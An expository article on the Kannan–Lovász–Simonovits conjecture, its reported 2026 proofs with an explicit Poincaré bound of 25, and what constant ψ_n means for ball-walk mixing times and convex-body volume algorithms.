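# What the proof of the KLS conjecture means for random-walk sampling and volume computation

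## What is the KLS conjecture, and why did it come from work on algorithms?

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture concerns the smallest surface that cuts a high-dimensional convex shape into two large pieces. A shape is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that some flat cut always comes close to the smallest possible area. A curved cut may have less area, but only by a fixed factor that is the same in every dimension. The conjecture stayed open until October 2026, when Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) proved it in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*.

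Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits came to this geometry while designing algorithms that estimate the volume of a convex body (a bounded convex set with some interior). These algorithms get random points from a random walk inside the body, and the walk has to run longer if the body is narrow somewhere between two large parts.

### Why volume calls for random points

You can estimate the area of a shape in the plane by laying a grid over it and counting the squares inside. With ten divisions along each axis, the grid has 100 squares in the plane and 1,000 cubes in space. In n dimensions it has 10ⁿ cells, which at n = 100 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Using a grid to average a function over the shape has the same problem, because it also requires checking every cell.

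The error of an average over N independent random points shrinks like 1/√N, and the dimension matters only through the variance of the function. The difficulty is getting random points inside the body. The obvious method is to enclose the body in a box, pick points uniformly at random from the box, and keep those that land in the body. For a ball in its tightest box, about 79% of the points land in the ball in two dimensions and 52% in three. In ten dimensions the rate is 0.25%, and in twenty it is about one in forty million.

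Algorithms for this problem can usually examine the body only through a membership oracle, a black box that takes a point and returns yes if the point lies in the body and no if it does not. Each use of the oracle is called a query, and an algorithm's efficiency is measured by the number of queries it makes. The algorithm also starts with one point in the body, the radius of a ball around that point that fits inside the body, and the radius of a ball that contains the body.

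Under these rules, according to Vempala (2005) in *Geometric Random Walks*, no deterministic algorithm whose running time grows like a fixed power of n can approximate the volume even to within an exponential factor. Randomized algorithms can do much better. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits (1997) recount in *Random Walks and an O∗(n5) Volume Algorithm for Convex Bodies* that Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Kannan found one in 1989 that, with high probability, gets as close to the true volume as one likes in polynomial time. Its running time was of order n²³, which is too slow to be practical.

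Their method replaced one ratio that was hopeless to estimate with many that were easy. It starts with a small ball inside the body, whose volume is given by a formula. The ball's radius then grows in stages by a factor of 2^(1/n), and each stage keeps only the part of the ball inside the body. Each piece therefore has at most twice the volume of the one before. The fraction of random points from the larger piece that fall in the smaller one estimates the ratio of their volumes, and these ratios, together with the volume of the first ball, give the volume of the body. The number of stages is only about n times a logarithm. The remaining problem is to draw a uniformly random point from a convex body.

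### Walking instead of throwing

The solution is to take a random walk from a point inside the body. The simplest version is the ball walk. Each step picks a random point in a small ball of radius δ around the current point and queries the oracle to check whether the new point lies in the body. If it does, the walk moves there; otherwise, it stays at the current point.

A distribution is stationary for a walk if one step leaves it unchanged. The uniform distribution is stationary for the ball walk because the walk is as likely to step from x to y as from y to x. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the walk's position approaches the uniform distribution from any starting point. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same region of the body. At a distance of 0.01, the walk's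 probability of being in any region is within one percentage point of the uniform probability. The mixing time is the number of steps needed to bring this distance below a chosen error.

Mixing time depends on the starting distribution. A start is M-warm when the ratio of its density to the target's never exceeds M, so no region starts with more than M times its target probability. The growing pieces of the volume algorithm provide warm starts. Each piece has at most twice the volume of the one before, so a uniform random point from one piece is a 2-warm start for the next. Starting from a single known point is called a cold start, and it isn't M-warm for any finite M.

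### What slows a walk down

Two rooms of one cubic metre each are joined by a corridor one centimetre square and half a metre long. A ball walk with steps of at most ten centimetres starts at a random point in one of the rooms. To reach the other room, it must cross the middle of the corridor, which it can do only from within ten centimetres of the middle. On the starting side, that stretch of corridor holds ten cubic centimetres, a hundred-thousandth of the room's volume, so the chance of crossing is at most one in 100,000 per step. After 10,000 steps, the walk is still on its starting side with probability at least 0.9, compared with 0.5 under the uniform distribution.

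This shape is usually called a dumbbell, and the Cheeger constant measures how severe its bottleneck is. Each cut that divides the body into two parts has a ratio, which is the area of the cut inside the body divided by the volume of the smaller part. The outer wall doesn't count towards the area. The Cheeger constant is the smallest ratio over all cuts, flat or curved. A cut across the corridor has a ratio of 0.0001 per metre. If the two rooms were open to each other along a full wall, the same cut would have a ratio of 1 per metre. For a distribution that is not uniform, mass replaces volume, and the boundary measure of the cut replaces area. The boundary measure is the mass of a thin layer along the cut divided by the layer's thickness.

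Convex bodies have no corridors like this. If a convex body contains both rooms, it also contains every straight segment from one room to the other, and those segments fill a passage about as wide as the rooms. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem makes this precise. *The Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits Conjecture* (Lee and Vempala, 2018) explains that if we replace each slice of the body at right angles to some axis with a ball of the same volume, the radius of these balls is a concave function of position along the axis. The radius therefore cannot shrink and then grow again, as it would along a corridor between two rooms.

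Curved cuts are harder to analyze than flat ones, and they can be shorter. In an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the shortest straight cut into two equal areas has length 0.707, while a circular arc around one corner divides the area equally with length 0.673. A 5% saving is too small to matter, but a high-dimensional body has much more room for curved surfaces, and it was far from obvious that the saving could not grow with the dimension n.

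### The conjecture

The KLS conjecture is about log-concave distributions, which are those with density proportional to exp(−V) for some convex function V. They include Gaussian, exponential and logistic distributions, as well as uniform distributions on convex bodies, for which V is zero inside the body and infinite outside. One reason to work with this class, rather than only with uniform distributions on convex bodies, is that any projection of a log-concave distribution is also log-concave. For example, projecting the uniform distribution on a convex body onto a line gives a log-concave distribution that is usually not uniform.

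The other standard convention is to make the distribution isotropic, which removes the uninteresting effects of scale and stretching. Doubling the size of a body halves its Cheeger constant, and stretching it in one direction makes the area of a cut across that direction smaller relative to the volume on either side. A distribution is isotropic if it has mean zero and its covariance matrix is the identity, so that its variance is one in every direction. A shift and a linear change of coordinates bring any convex body into this position, and the result is unique up to rotation.

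The KLS constant ψ_n is the largest value of 1/(Cheeger constant) among all isotropic log-concave distributions in dimension n. The conjecture is that ψ_n stays below one universal constant for every n. (Lee and Vempala's survey uses ψ for the Cheeger constant itself, which turns its inequalities upside down by comparison.)

This is equivalent to the version about flat cuts because the best flat cuts of isotropic distributions all have the same ratio up to a constant factor. The ratio for a flat cut depends only on the distribution's projection onto a line perpendicular to the cut. That projection is a one-dimensional log-concave distribution with variance one, and the best ratio for any such distribution lies between two fixed positive numbers. So if flat cuts are near-optimal, the Cheeger constant cannot approach zero as n grows, and the converse also holds.

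For example, the hyperplane x₁ = 0 cuts the standard Gaussian in half. The boundary measure is the density of a one-dimensional Gaussian at its centre, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, because the other n − 1 coordinates integrate to one. The smaller side has mass 1/2, so the ratio is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 in every dimension. Moving the hyperplane away from the centre raises the ratio, to about 1.53 at distance 1. A sphere around the origin that holds half the mass also has a higher ratio, about 1.13 when n is large. Among all sets of a given mass, half-spaces have the smallest boundary measure under the Gaussian, so its Cheeger constant is exactly √(2/π).

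Bizeul and colleagues give the conjecture in three forms. Let X be a random point from an isotropic log-concave distribution μ, and let c and C be universal constants. The isoperimetric form is the one about cuts: for every set A with a smooth boundary,

boundary measure of A ≥ c · min{μ(A), 1 − μ(A)}.

The second form is a Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary overall if it varies little from place to place: for every smooth function f,

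Var f(X) ≤ C · E|∇f(X)|².

The smallest C that works for a given distribution is its Poincaré constant, C_P. It determines how fast heat spreads evenly through the distribution. The ball walk is a discrete version of the same diffusion, so the constant also appears in mixing times.

In the third form the subject is concentration. Call f 1-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than the distance moved. For every such f and every t > 0,

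P(|f(X) − E f(X)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−ct).

So any quantity that depends on X in this way is usually within a constant distance of its mean, however many coordinates X has. Gaussian tails decay faster than exp(−ct), but the tails of the exponential distribution on a line decay only at this rate, so no faster rate can hold for the whole class.

Several people's results together show that these three conjectures are equivalent. Jeff Cheeger showed that a good isoperimetric ratio implies a good Poincaré constant, and Mikhail Gromov and Vitali Milman derived concentration from that. The reverse implications need convexity. A dumbbell of modest diameter has good concentration, since no 1-Lipschitz function can vary by more than the diameter, but its neck can be arbitrarily thin, which makes its isoperimetric ratio arbitrarily bad. For log-concave distributions, Peter Buser and later Michel Ledoux showed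 that a good Poincaré constant implies a good isoperimetric ratio, and Emanuel Milman showed that good concentration does too. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* that the largest C_P among isotropic log-concave distributions is of order ψ_n², and then prove that C_P is at most 25.

The isotropic case covers every other. Suppose a log-concave distribution has covariance matrix Σ with largest eigenvalue λ, the variance in its longest direction. Write its random point as Σ^(1/2) Y, up to a shift, with Y isotropic. The change of coordinates multiplies the squared gradient of a function by at most λ, so a Poincaré constant of at most C for Y becomes at most Cλ for the original. In the other direction, the linear function that measures position along the longest direction has variance λ and gradient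 of length one, so C_P is at least λ. Hence

λ ≤ C_P ≤ Cλ.

One entry from the covariance matrix's list of eigenvalues therefore fixes the Poincaré constant of any log-concave distribution up to a universal factor.

### The paper of 1995

Dyer, Frieze and Kannan had already linked the running time of their volume algorithm to an isoperimetric question in 1989 and conjectured a bound. The first proven bounds used the diameter d of the body, the greatest distance between any two of its points. Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan, and separately Lovász and Simonovits, proved that the Cheeger constant is at least 1/d. Dyer and Frieze improved this to 2/d. Analysts had long known a related result, the Payne–Weinberger inequality, which bounds the Poincaré constant of a convex body from above by d²/π².

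No better bound in terms of the diameter is possible, because a cut across the middle of a long thin cylinder has area only about 2/d times the volume of either half. But Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits pointed out in *Isoperimetric Problems for Convex Bodies and a Localization Lemma* that volume algorithms apply these bounds to bodies that are already fairly round, for which the diameter is a poor guide to how small a cut can be. The bodies below are all isotropic, so the largest eigenvalue of each body's covariance is 1.

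| Isotropic body | Squared diameter | Payne–Weinberger bound on C_P at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4(n + 2) | 41 |
| Cube | 12n | 122 |
| Regular simplex | 2(n + 1)(n + 2) | 2,088 |

For the cube, the true Poincaré constant is 12/π², about 1.2, in every dimension, so the diameter bound is too large by a factor of exactly n. The bound is even looser for the simplex, the n-dimensional version of the triangle and the tetrahedron. Its corners lie at distance √(n(n + 2)) from the centre, about 101 when n = 100, while a typical point lies at a distance of about 10. The diameter depends on these corners, which contain almost none of the volume, whereas the covariance depends on where the volume is. The covariance still handles the cylinder correctly, because a long body has a large variance along its length.

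The main theorem of 1995 was a partial result towards the conjecture. It replaced the diameter with M₁, the average distance of a point of the body from its centre of gravity, and gave a lower bound of (ln 2)/M₁. The theorem's ratio uses the product of the two volumes, divided by the total, instead of the smaller volume, which changes the ratio by at most a factor of two. In an isotropic body the average squared distance from the centre is n, one for each coordinate, so M₁ is at most √n. The Cheeger constant is therefore at least of order 1/√n, and ψ_n is at most of order √n. This improved on the diameter bound for the simplex, which is of order 1/n, but not on the one for the cube, which is already of order 1/√n.

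The proof used the localization lemma, which Lovász and Simonovits had introduced shortly before and which reduces a problem in n dimensions to a problem on a line. If the inequality fails for some body and some cut, we can express the failure as two functions, g and h, that both have a positive integral over the body. We slice the body with a hyperplane that halves the integral of g. The integral of h is still positive on at least one side, so we keep that side and slice again in a new direction. In the limit the pieces shrink to a needle, a line segment whose weight depends on how fast the vanishing cross-section widens or narrows along it. Both integrals can still be made positive on a suitable needle, so a counterexample in n dimensions would yield a one-dimensional counterexample, which ordinary calculus rules out.

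Kannan and colleagues had reasons to think that √n was not optimal. A second theorem in the same paper, based on the lengths of chords through each point, gave a constant bound for the isotropic ball, though only the trivial 1/n for the simplex. They also proved that their coefficient is at most 10/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, by considering the flat cut through the centre of gravity at right angles to the longest direction. They conjectured that this upper bound is always correct up to a constant factor, which is the original form of the KLS conjecture.

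The gap mattered for the algorithms. In the volume algorithm they published two years later, Kannan and colleagues had to intersect the body with a ball of radius of order √n at one stage to limit its diameter. They suspected that only the proof required this step, and remarked that a suitable isoperimetric inequality, using the second moment instead of the diameter, would make it unnecessary. Closing the gap mattered more for the speed of the walk itself. From a warm start in an isotropic body, the 1995 bound gives the ball walk a mixing time of order n³, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant ψ_n would reduce that to n². Lee and Vempala note that n² would be the best possible bound, because the walk needs that many steps on the isotropic cube.

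## What was proved in October 2026, and how large is the constant?

Three groups proved the KLS conjecture within days of each other in October 2026, and one of them gave an explicit bound of 25 on the Poincaré constant. Earlier work had already reduced the bound on ψ_n from order √n in 1995 to order (log n)^{1/4} by the summer of 2026.

### From √n to the fourth root of log n

The first improvement on √n that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan list dates from 2011, when Olivier Guédon and Emanuel Milman estimated how tightly the points of an isotropic log-concave distribution cluster around the sphere of radius √n. Their estimate, combined with an earlier inequality of Sergey Bobkov, gives a bound of order n^(5/12) on ψ_n.

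Most of the later work uses stochastic localization, which Ronen Eldan introduced in 2013. The method multiplies the density by a Gaussian factor that narrows over time and whose centre moves at random. The distribution gathers into a smaller and smaller region, but the average over all the random outcomes is still the original distribution. A narrow Gaussian factor guarantees a good Poincaré constant, so the difficulty is to show that the covariance does not grow too large before the factor is narrow enough.

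Eldan's method, combined with the 2011 estimate, gave a bound of n^(1/3)·√(log n), and Lee and Vempala improved it to n^(1/4) in 2017. Yuansi Chen then proved a bound of exp(C√(log n)·log log n), which is smaller than any fixed positive power of n once n is large enough. Bo'az Klartag and Joseph Lehec improved this to (log n)⁵ in 2022. Arun Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala lowered the exponent of log n to 3.2226 the same year, and Klartag lowered it to 1/2 in 2023.

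*The KLS Constant is O(log^(1/4) n)* (Letwin, July 2026) was the last step before October. Letwin proved the Poincaré inequality with the sharp constant 2 for quadratic forms ⟨Mx, x⟩, where M is a symmetric matrix. This gives a bound on the third moments of an isotropic log-concave distribution that does not depend on n. Klartag had shown in 2023 that C_P is at most a constant times √(log n) times the size of those third moments, so ψ_n is at most of order (log n)^(1/4). A better estimate of the third moments could not have removed the √(log n) factor from the bound on C_P, because some distributions have third moments of constant order.

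The table evaluates these bounds at n = 1,000,000 and squares them because mixing times depend on ψ_n². Logarithms are natural, and all unknown constants are set to 1.

| Date | Growth allowed for ψ_n | Its square at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | √n | 1,000,000 |
| 2011 | n^(5/12) | 100,000 |
| 2013 | n^(1/3)·√(log n) | 138,000 |
| 2017 | n^(1/4) | 1,000 |
| 2021 | exp(√(log n)·log log n) | 300 million |
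| 2022 | (log n)⁵ | 250 billion |
| 2022 | (log n)^3.2226 | 22 million |
| 2023 | √(log n) | 14 |
| July 2026 | (log n)^(1/4) | 3.7 |
| 1 October 2026 | 4^(log* n) | 4,096 |
| 4 October 2026 | none | a constant |

Some of the celebrated advances appear in the right-hand column as large increases, because they were theorems about what happens as n goes to infinity. The bound (log n)⁵, for instance, drops below n^(1/4) only beyond about 10³⁹ dimensions. For a body with a million dimensions, the big drops came in 2017 and 2023.

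### Four days in October

The first version of Song and Zhang's *An O(1) Bound for the KLS Constant* (2026), posted on 1 October, bounded ψ_n by C·4^(log* n), where log* n is the number of times the natural logarithm must be applied to n to reach a result of at most 1. Starting from one million, the results are 13.8, 2.6 and 0.97, so its log* is 3. A number with a million digits has a log* of 4.

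So the growth with n had almost vanished, but each unit of log* multiplies the bound on ψ_n² by 16. With unknown constants left out, the new formula gives a better bound than Letwin's only once n has about 480 billion digits. The paper was important for its method. A second version, posted on 4 October and 140 pages long, removes the dependence on n altogether.

Bizeul and colleagues took a criterion from the first version and completed the proof differently, in 32 pages. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan were close to finishing their manuscript when the first version appeared. Their argument differs from the other two and is the one that gives the explicit constant.

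Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and mathematical ideas in their paper. They suggested one idea themselves, the suspension described below, and otherwise worked mostly on understanding the proofs and explaining them better. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe long exchanges with several AI models, in which they proposed the overall strategies and the models helped develop the central estimates. Letwin reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Pro pointed out a special case of the key inequality and wrote the technical arguments in the appendix. Song and Zhang's abstract does not mention AI.

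### Tilting the distribution

If the conjecture were false, there would be isotropic log-concave distributions with a function f that has variance 1 and a tiny mean squared gradient. Such a function can't be linear, because in isotropic position a linear function with variance 1 has a gradient of length exactly 1. Letwin's theorem excludes quadratic forms, whose mean squared gradient is at least half their variance. A full proof has to exclude all other functions, which requires some control over polynomials of every degree.

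The control comes from exponential tilts. Tilting a distribution μ by a vector z means multiplying its density by e^(z·x) and rescaling so that the total mass is 1. This shifts mass in the direction of z. Tilting a standard Gaussian moves its centre to z, while tilting the uniform distribution on a cube concentrates mass near one side or corner. If μ is log-concave, so is the tilted distribution, because the tilt only adds a linear term to the exponent.

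For a fixed function f, let F(z) be the average of f under the distribution tilted by z. Bizeul and colleagues call F the tilt average. The first derivatives of F at z = 0 are the covariances of f with the coordinates, so they detect any linear part of f. The derivatives of order d at z = 0 are the averages of the products of f with certain polynomials of degree d.

The criterion of Song and Zhang turns bounds on these derivatives into a Poincaré inequality. Write T_d for the d-th Taylor coefficient of F at zero, which is the array of all derivatives of order d divided by d!, and measure its size by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that some R ≥ 1 satisfies

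|T_d| ≤ R^d · √(E f(X)²)

for every f and every d ≥ 1. Then C_P ≤ C·R², with C universal. The Taylor coefficients may grow exponentially with the degree, provided that the rate of growth does not depend on the dimension.

The one-sided exponential distribution, with density e^(−y) for y ≥ 0, shows the criterion at work in one dimension. (Its mean is 1 instead of 0, but a shift changes nothing here.) Tilting it by z gives another exponential distribution, with rate 1 − z. Take f(y) = e^(sy), where s must be below 1/2 for the variance to be finite. Then

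F(z) = (1 − z)/(1 − z − s),

and from the first degree on, each Taylor coefficient is 1/(1 − s) times the one before. This ratio is always below 2 and comes as close to 2 as one likes. In fact R = 2 works for every f, and R² = 4 turns out to be exactly the Poincaré constant of this distribution.

### Why the criterion is true

Bizeul and colleagues' proof of the criterion starts with the worst function, an f with variance 1 and the smallest possible mean squared gradient, λ = 1/C_P. They split the gradient of f into its average, a constant vector, and a remainder with mean zero. They set the average aside and solve a differential equation to turn the remainder into a new function with several components, scaled so that its gradient has the same mean square as the remainder. They then split that gradient in the same way, and continue.

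Each round subtracts the square of a constant from the total, which starts at λ. Log-concavity ensures that nothing is left in the end, so the squares add up to λ. The proof of the criterion makes substantial use of log-concavity only in this step.

But the constants cannot be large if λ is small. Each constant after the first is a first-order Taylor coefficient of a tilt average from the previous round, up to a factor of order √λ. Another identity relates coefficients of order d in one round to coefficients of order 2d from d rounds earlier. When the coefficients are squared, this exchange introduces a factor of about λ^d, up to a constant to the power d and an error term that the proof controls separately. Each repetition doubles the order, starting from 1.

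Under the hypothesis, the squared coefficients can grow like R^(2d), while the exchange contributes powers of λ. If λR² is below a certain small constant, the powers of λ more than offset that growth. The constants from the rounds up to the point where more than half of λ should have gone then account for at most 11% of λ, which is a contradiction. So λ is at least a constant divided by R², and C_P = 1/λ is at most a constant times R².

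### Finding an R for every dimension

It remained to show that one R works for all isotropic log-concave distributions. Bizeul and colleagues did this through cumulants, the derivatives at zero of log E e^(z·X). The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the covariance matrix, and the third measures skewness. Their theorem fixes one index of the m-th cumulant in the direction of a unit vector and bounds the sum of squares of the remaining entries by

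K^(m−1) · ((m−1)!)²,

with a universal K. The factorial has to be there, because the m-th cumulant of the one-sided exponential is exactly (m−1)!.

For m = 2, the statement is isotropy. For m = 3, it is the third-moment bound from the summer of 2026, with constant 8. The proof then uses stochastic localization to go from each order to the next. As the localized distribution changes, the random part of the change in its m-th cumulant depends on the (m+1)-th, so bounding the m-th cumulant's total fluctuation over time bounds the (m+1)-th. The proof uses Eldan's original version of the process, in which the expected covariance shrinks like e^(−t), so the totals over all time stay finite.

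These bounds apply to cumulants of X, but the criterion needs bounds for an arbitrary function f. Suspension extends them to f by taking N independent copies of X and adding one new coordinate, which is the sum of f over the copies, divided by √N, plus a little random noise. For smooth f and large N, each copy has so little influence on the new coordinate that the joint distribution in Nn + 1 dimensions is still log-concave. The cumulants of this joint distribution include the derivatives of the tilt average of f. Applying the cumulant theorem in the larger space cancels the factorials and gives R = √(2K).

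Here N may have to be enormous, depending on f and on the distribution. The cumulant bound can be applied in a space of arbitrarily high dimension because it does not grow with the dimension. A bound that grew even logarithmically would have been useless at this point.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan bound the same Taylor coefficients without a random process. They look for the distribution and function that together maximize the ratio of each coefficient to the previous one. At a maximum, no small change to either can increase this ratio, which gives enough equations and inequalities to bound it. They show that, from the third degree on, the squared coefficients grow by a factor of at most 22.3 per degree.

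The number 25 is the sum of 24 and 1. The 24 is an upper bound on the constant needed to recover a function from its gradient after the average gradient has been removed, and it must be larger than the growth factor of 22.3. The average gradient contributes the 1. The authors say that they have not fully optimized the result. It is already far better than the bound obtained by tracking the constants through the proof by Bizeul and colleagues, which takes K to be at least 64 and so cannot give a bound on C_P below 12,800.

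### Why the constant is at least 4

The one-sided exponential also limits how far anyone can improve on 25. It has variance 1, so after a shift it is isotropic. For f(y) = e^(sy) with 0 < s < 1/2, elementary integrals give

Var f = s² / ((1 − 2s)(1 − s)²) and E f′² = s² / (1 − 2s).

The ratio of the first to the second is 1/(1 − s)², which is close to 1 when s is small and f is nearly linear, 2.8 at s = 0.4, and 3.8 at s = 0.49. It approaches 4 as s approaches 1/2, so no constant below 4 can work.

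For this distribution 4 is also enough. If g = f − f(0), integration by parts gives E g² = 2 E[g g′], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right side by 2√(E g² · E g′²). Hence E g² ≤ 4 E g′². The variance of f is at most E g², and g′ = f′, so the variance is at most 4 E f′². The lower bound of 4 holds for every n, because we can add independent isotropic log-concave coordinates and use a function of the exponential coordinate alone. The best universal constant therefore lies between 4 and 25.

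The exact value of the constant within that range is unknown. One guess is that it is 4 for all functions, because exponential distributions also attain the sharp constant 2 for quadratic forms.

The upper bound on C_P also gives a bound on cuts. Letwin records that for every log-concave distribution, the squared reciprocal of the Cheeger constant is at most π times C_P. With C_P ≤ 25, this gives ψ_n ≤ 8.9, or a Cheeger constant of at least 0.11. The flat cut through the middle of an isotropic cube has a ratio of 0.58 in every dimension, so ψ_n is at least 1.73. The cube gives a larger lower bound on ψ_n than the exponential does, even though its Poincaré constant is much smaller.

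### What the last step was worth

The October proofs removed a factor of √(log n) from the July bound. In a million dimensions, that factor is 3.7, which is less than the proved constant of 25 and even less than 4, the smallest value the constant could have. The factor does not reach 25 until n is about 10²⁷¹. Earlier improvements were much larger in a million dimensions. The 2017 bound was 1,000 times smaller than the 1995 bound, and the 2023 bound was about 70 times smaller again. On paper, these earlier results had already made sampling algorithms thousands of times faster before the conjecture was proved.

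*Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (Zhang, 2026), which announced the proof for Microsoft Research on 21 October, described it as removing "a major theoretical obstacle" to understanding the efficiency of randomized algorithms. The proof improves that understanding without changing how many steps a random walk takes on any given distribution.

The July bound had an unspecified constant C, so it showed how a guarantee grows with n but gave no number for any particular n. With the explicit constant, we now know that a 1-Lipschitz function has a standard deviation of at most 5 under any isotropic log-concave distribution, for every n.

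*Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, a November 2026 survey, states the new bound in terms of the spectral gap, the rate at which a diffusion loses its dependence on its starting point. The gap is at least 1/25 divided by the largest variance in any direction. The Langevin diffusion is a continuous random motion that has the target as its stationary distribution. Its chi-squared distance from the target, a measure of error based on the squared ratio of densities, shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t/C_P), where C_P is the reciprocal of the gap. In the isotropic case, this distance falls from 1 to 0.0001 within a time of about 115. If the true constant were 4, the guarantee would be about 18, so lowering 25 can improve it by a factor of at most 6.25, in any dimension. A computer has to split the motion into discrete steps, which requires more computation, but explicit step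 counts can now use a known constant.

Removing a slowly growing factor also simplifies results that use the Poincaré constant. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (November 2026), a learning theory paper, proves a lower bound on how steep certain fitted models must be. The concentration bound behind its theorem has a factor of log d, where d is the dimension of the data, because it relies on Klartag's 2023 estimate. At d = 1,000,000, that factor is about 14. Using the KLS theorem instead replaces the factor with a constant and requires no other change to the argument.

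## How does the theorem bound the mixing time of the ball walk?

In an isotropic convex body, the ball walk mixes in about n²·ψ_n² steps from a warm start. The KLS theorem bounds ψ_n by a constant, so the mixing time is about n² steps, up to logarithmic factors. The argument dates from the 1990s and uses ψ_n only once, to bound the area of a cut, so each better bound on ψ_n immediately gave a better mixing-time bound.

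### The length of a step

The ball walk's only parameter is the step length δ, the radius of the ball around the current point from which the walk picks its proposals. If a proposal falls outside the body, the walk stays where it is. Each proposal requires n normal random numbers for the direction and one random number for the distance. Each step uses one query, so the mixing time equals the number of queries needed to mix.

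The probability that the walk moves from x is the local conductance ℓ(x), the fraction of the δ-ball around x that lies inside the body. ℓ(x) is equal to 1 deep in the interior and about 1/2 next to a flat face. At a corner of a cube it is 2⁻ⁿ, because a step stays inside the cube only if all n coordinates move inwards. In 100 dimensions, a walk that starts at a corner takes about 10³⁰ steps on average to make its first move.

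Few points are that close to a corner, but in high dimensions most of a body's volume is near its surface, so a long step usually ends outside. How long a step can be depends on how much room the body has around its centre. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, 2026) includes a short proof that an isotropic convex body always contains the unit ball around its mean. The distance of a random point from any supporting hyperplane is a non-negative log-concave variable, so its variance is at most the square of its mean. The variance is 1 for an isotropic body, so the mean distance, which is also the centre's distance from the hyperplane, is at least 1.

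That bounds the rejections. Pyramids with tips at the centre and bases on the surface fill the body, and each has height at least 1, so the surface area is at most n times the volume. The average outward distance a step moves perpendicular to a given plane is 0.4·δ/√n, counting inward steps as zero. The walk therefore rejects at most a fraction 0.4·δ√n of its proposals from a uniformly random point. *Faster polytope rounding, sampling, and volume computation via a sublinear "Ball Walk"* (2019) gives nearly the same bound, showing that the average local conductance is at least 1 − δ√n/(2r) for a body that contains a ball of radius r. With r = 1 and δ = 1/√n, the walk moves at least half the time.

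Longer steps are rejected more often. In the isotropic cube, which has sides of length 2√3 (about 3.46), the average acceptance rate for steps of length δ is close to exp(−0.23·δ√n). At n = 1,000, the walk accepts 79% of proposals with δ = 1/√n (about 0.03), 10% with steps ten times as long, and only about one in 1,500 with δ = 1. Much shorter steps are also inefficient because the walk barely moves, so δ has to be of order 1/√n.

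A step of length about δ spreads over n coordinates, so each coordinate changes by about δ/√n, which is 1/n when δ = 1/√n.

### From escape probabilities to mixing time

If a set A holds at most half the body's volume, its conductance is the probability that the walk, started at a uniformly random point of A, is outside A one step later. The conductance φ of the walk is the smallest conductance of any such set. For the two rooms with a thin corridor, φ is at most one in 100,000.

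A walk in a set with conductance φ needs about 1/φ steps just to get out, so the mixing time cannot be much shorter than that. The upper bound is the useful direction. Mark Jerrum and Alistair Sinclair proved one for finite Markov chains, and Lovász and Simonovits extended it to arbitrary ones in *Random Walks in a Convex Body and an Improved Volume Algorithm* (1993). In the form that Lee and Vempala give, the total variation distance from the target after t steps, starting from an M-warm distribution, is at most

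√M · (1 − φ²/2)ᵗ.

Vempala sketches a proof that doesn't use eigenvalues. It assumes a lazy walk, which stays put with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves as usual. This prevents the walk from alternating forever between two halves of the space, but reduces φ by a factor of two.

Consider functions g with values between 0 and 1 whose average over the body is a. Let h_t(a) be the largest amount by which the average of such a g under the walk's distribution at time t can exceed a. Sets correspond to functions g that take only the values 0 and 1, so if h_t(a) is small for every a, the walk has mixed. h_t is concave in a because both averages are linear in g.

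Now take a set A of mass a ≤ 1/2 and let P_u(A) be the chance that one step from u ends in A. Laziness makes this chance at least 1/2 when u is in A and at most 1/2 when it is not. So P_u(A) is the average of two functions that also have values between 0 and 1:

- g₁ is 2P_u(A) − 1 inside A and 0 outside.
- g₂ is 1 inside A and 2P_u(A) outside.

Write F for the flow out of A, the probability that X is in A and Y is not. In equilibrium the same flow comes back, so g₁ has average a − 2F over the body and g₂ has average a + 2F. The excess in A at time t is therefore at most the mean of h_{t−1}(a − 2F) and h_{t−1}(a + 2F). Since h_{t−1} is concave and F is at least φa, this gives

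h_t(a) ≤ ½·h_{t−1}(a − 2φa) + ½·h_{t−1}(a + 2φa).

An M-warm start puts at most min(Ma, 1) into a set of mass a, so h₀(a) is at most √M·√a. Replacing h_{t−1} by √a on the right-hand side gives at most (1 − φ²/2)·√a, so each step shrinks the bound by that factor. Sets with more than half the mass work the same way, with 1 − a in place of a. The error falls below ε after

(2/φ²) · ln(√M/ε)

steps. The square of φ is the reason that ψ_n² appears in the final bound.

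### Corners, and why the start has to be warm

The theorem alone does not give a useful mixing-time bound for the ball walk. When the walk is in a tiny box in the corner of a cube, its chance of leaving the box in one step is about 2⁻ⁿ. So φ is at most about 2⁻ⁿ, and the theorem's bound on the mixing time is exponential in n.

But the box has sides of length 1/n², so at n = 100 it holds only about 10⁻⁴⁵⁴ of the isotropic cube's volume. A 2-warm start puts at most twice that much probability in the box, and the same bound holds at every later step because each step of the walk preserves warmness. Even if the walk stayed stuck there forever, the effect on the total variation distance would be negligible.

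The s-conductance ignores such sets. Vempala defines it as the smallest value of F/(a − s) over sets whose mass a lies between s and 1/2. Zhang (2026), in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk*, explains how to choose s. A set of mass at most s has at most Ms of the starting probability, so with s = ε/(2M) the ignored sets account for at most half the allowed error. The Lovász–Simonovits theorem then gives a mixing time of order

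(1/φ_s²) · log(2M/ε),

where φ_s is the s-conductance. If the walk starts at a single point, no finite M exists and there is no s to choose.

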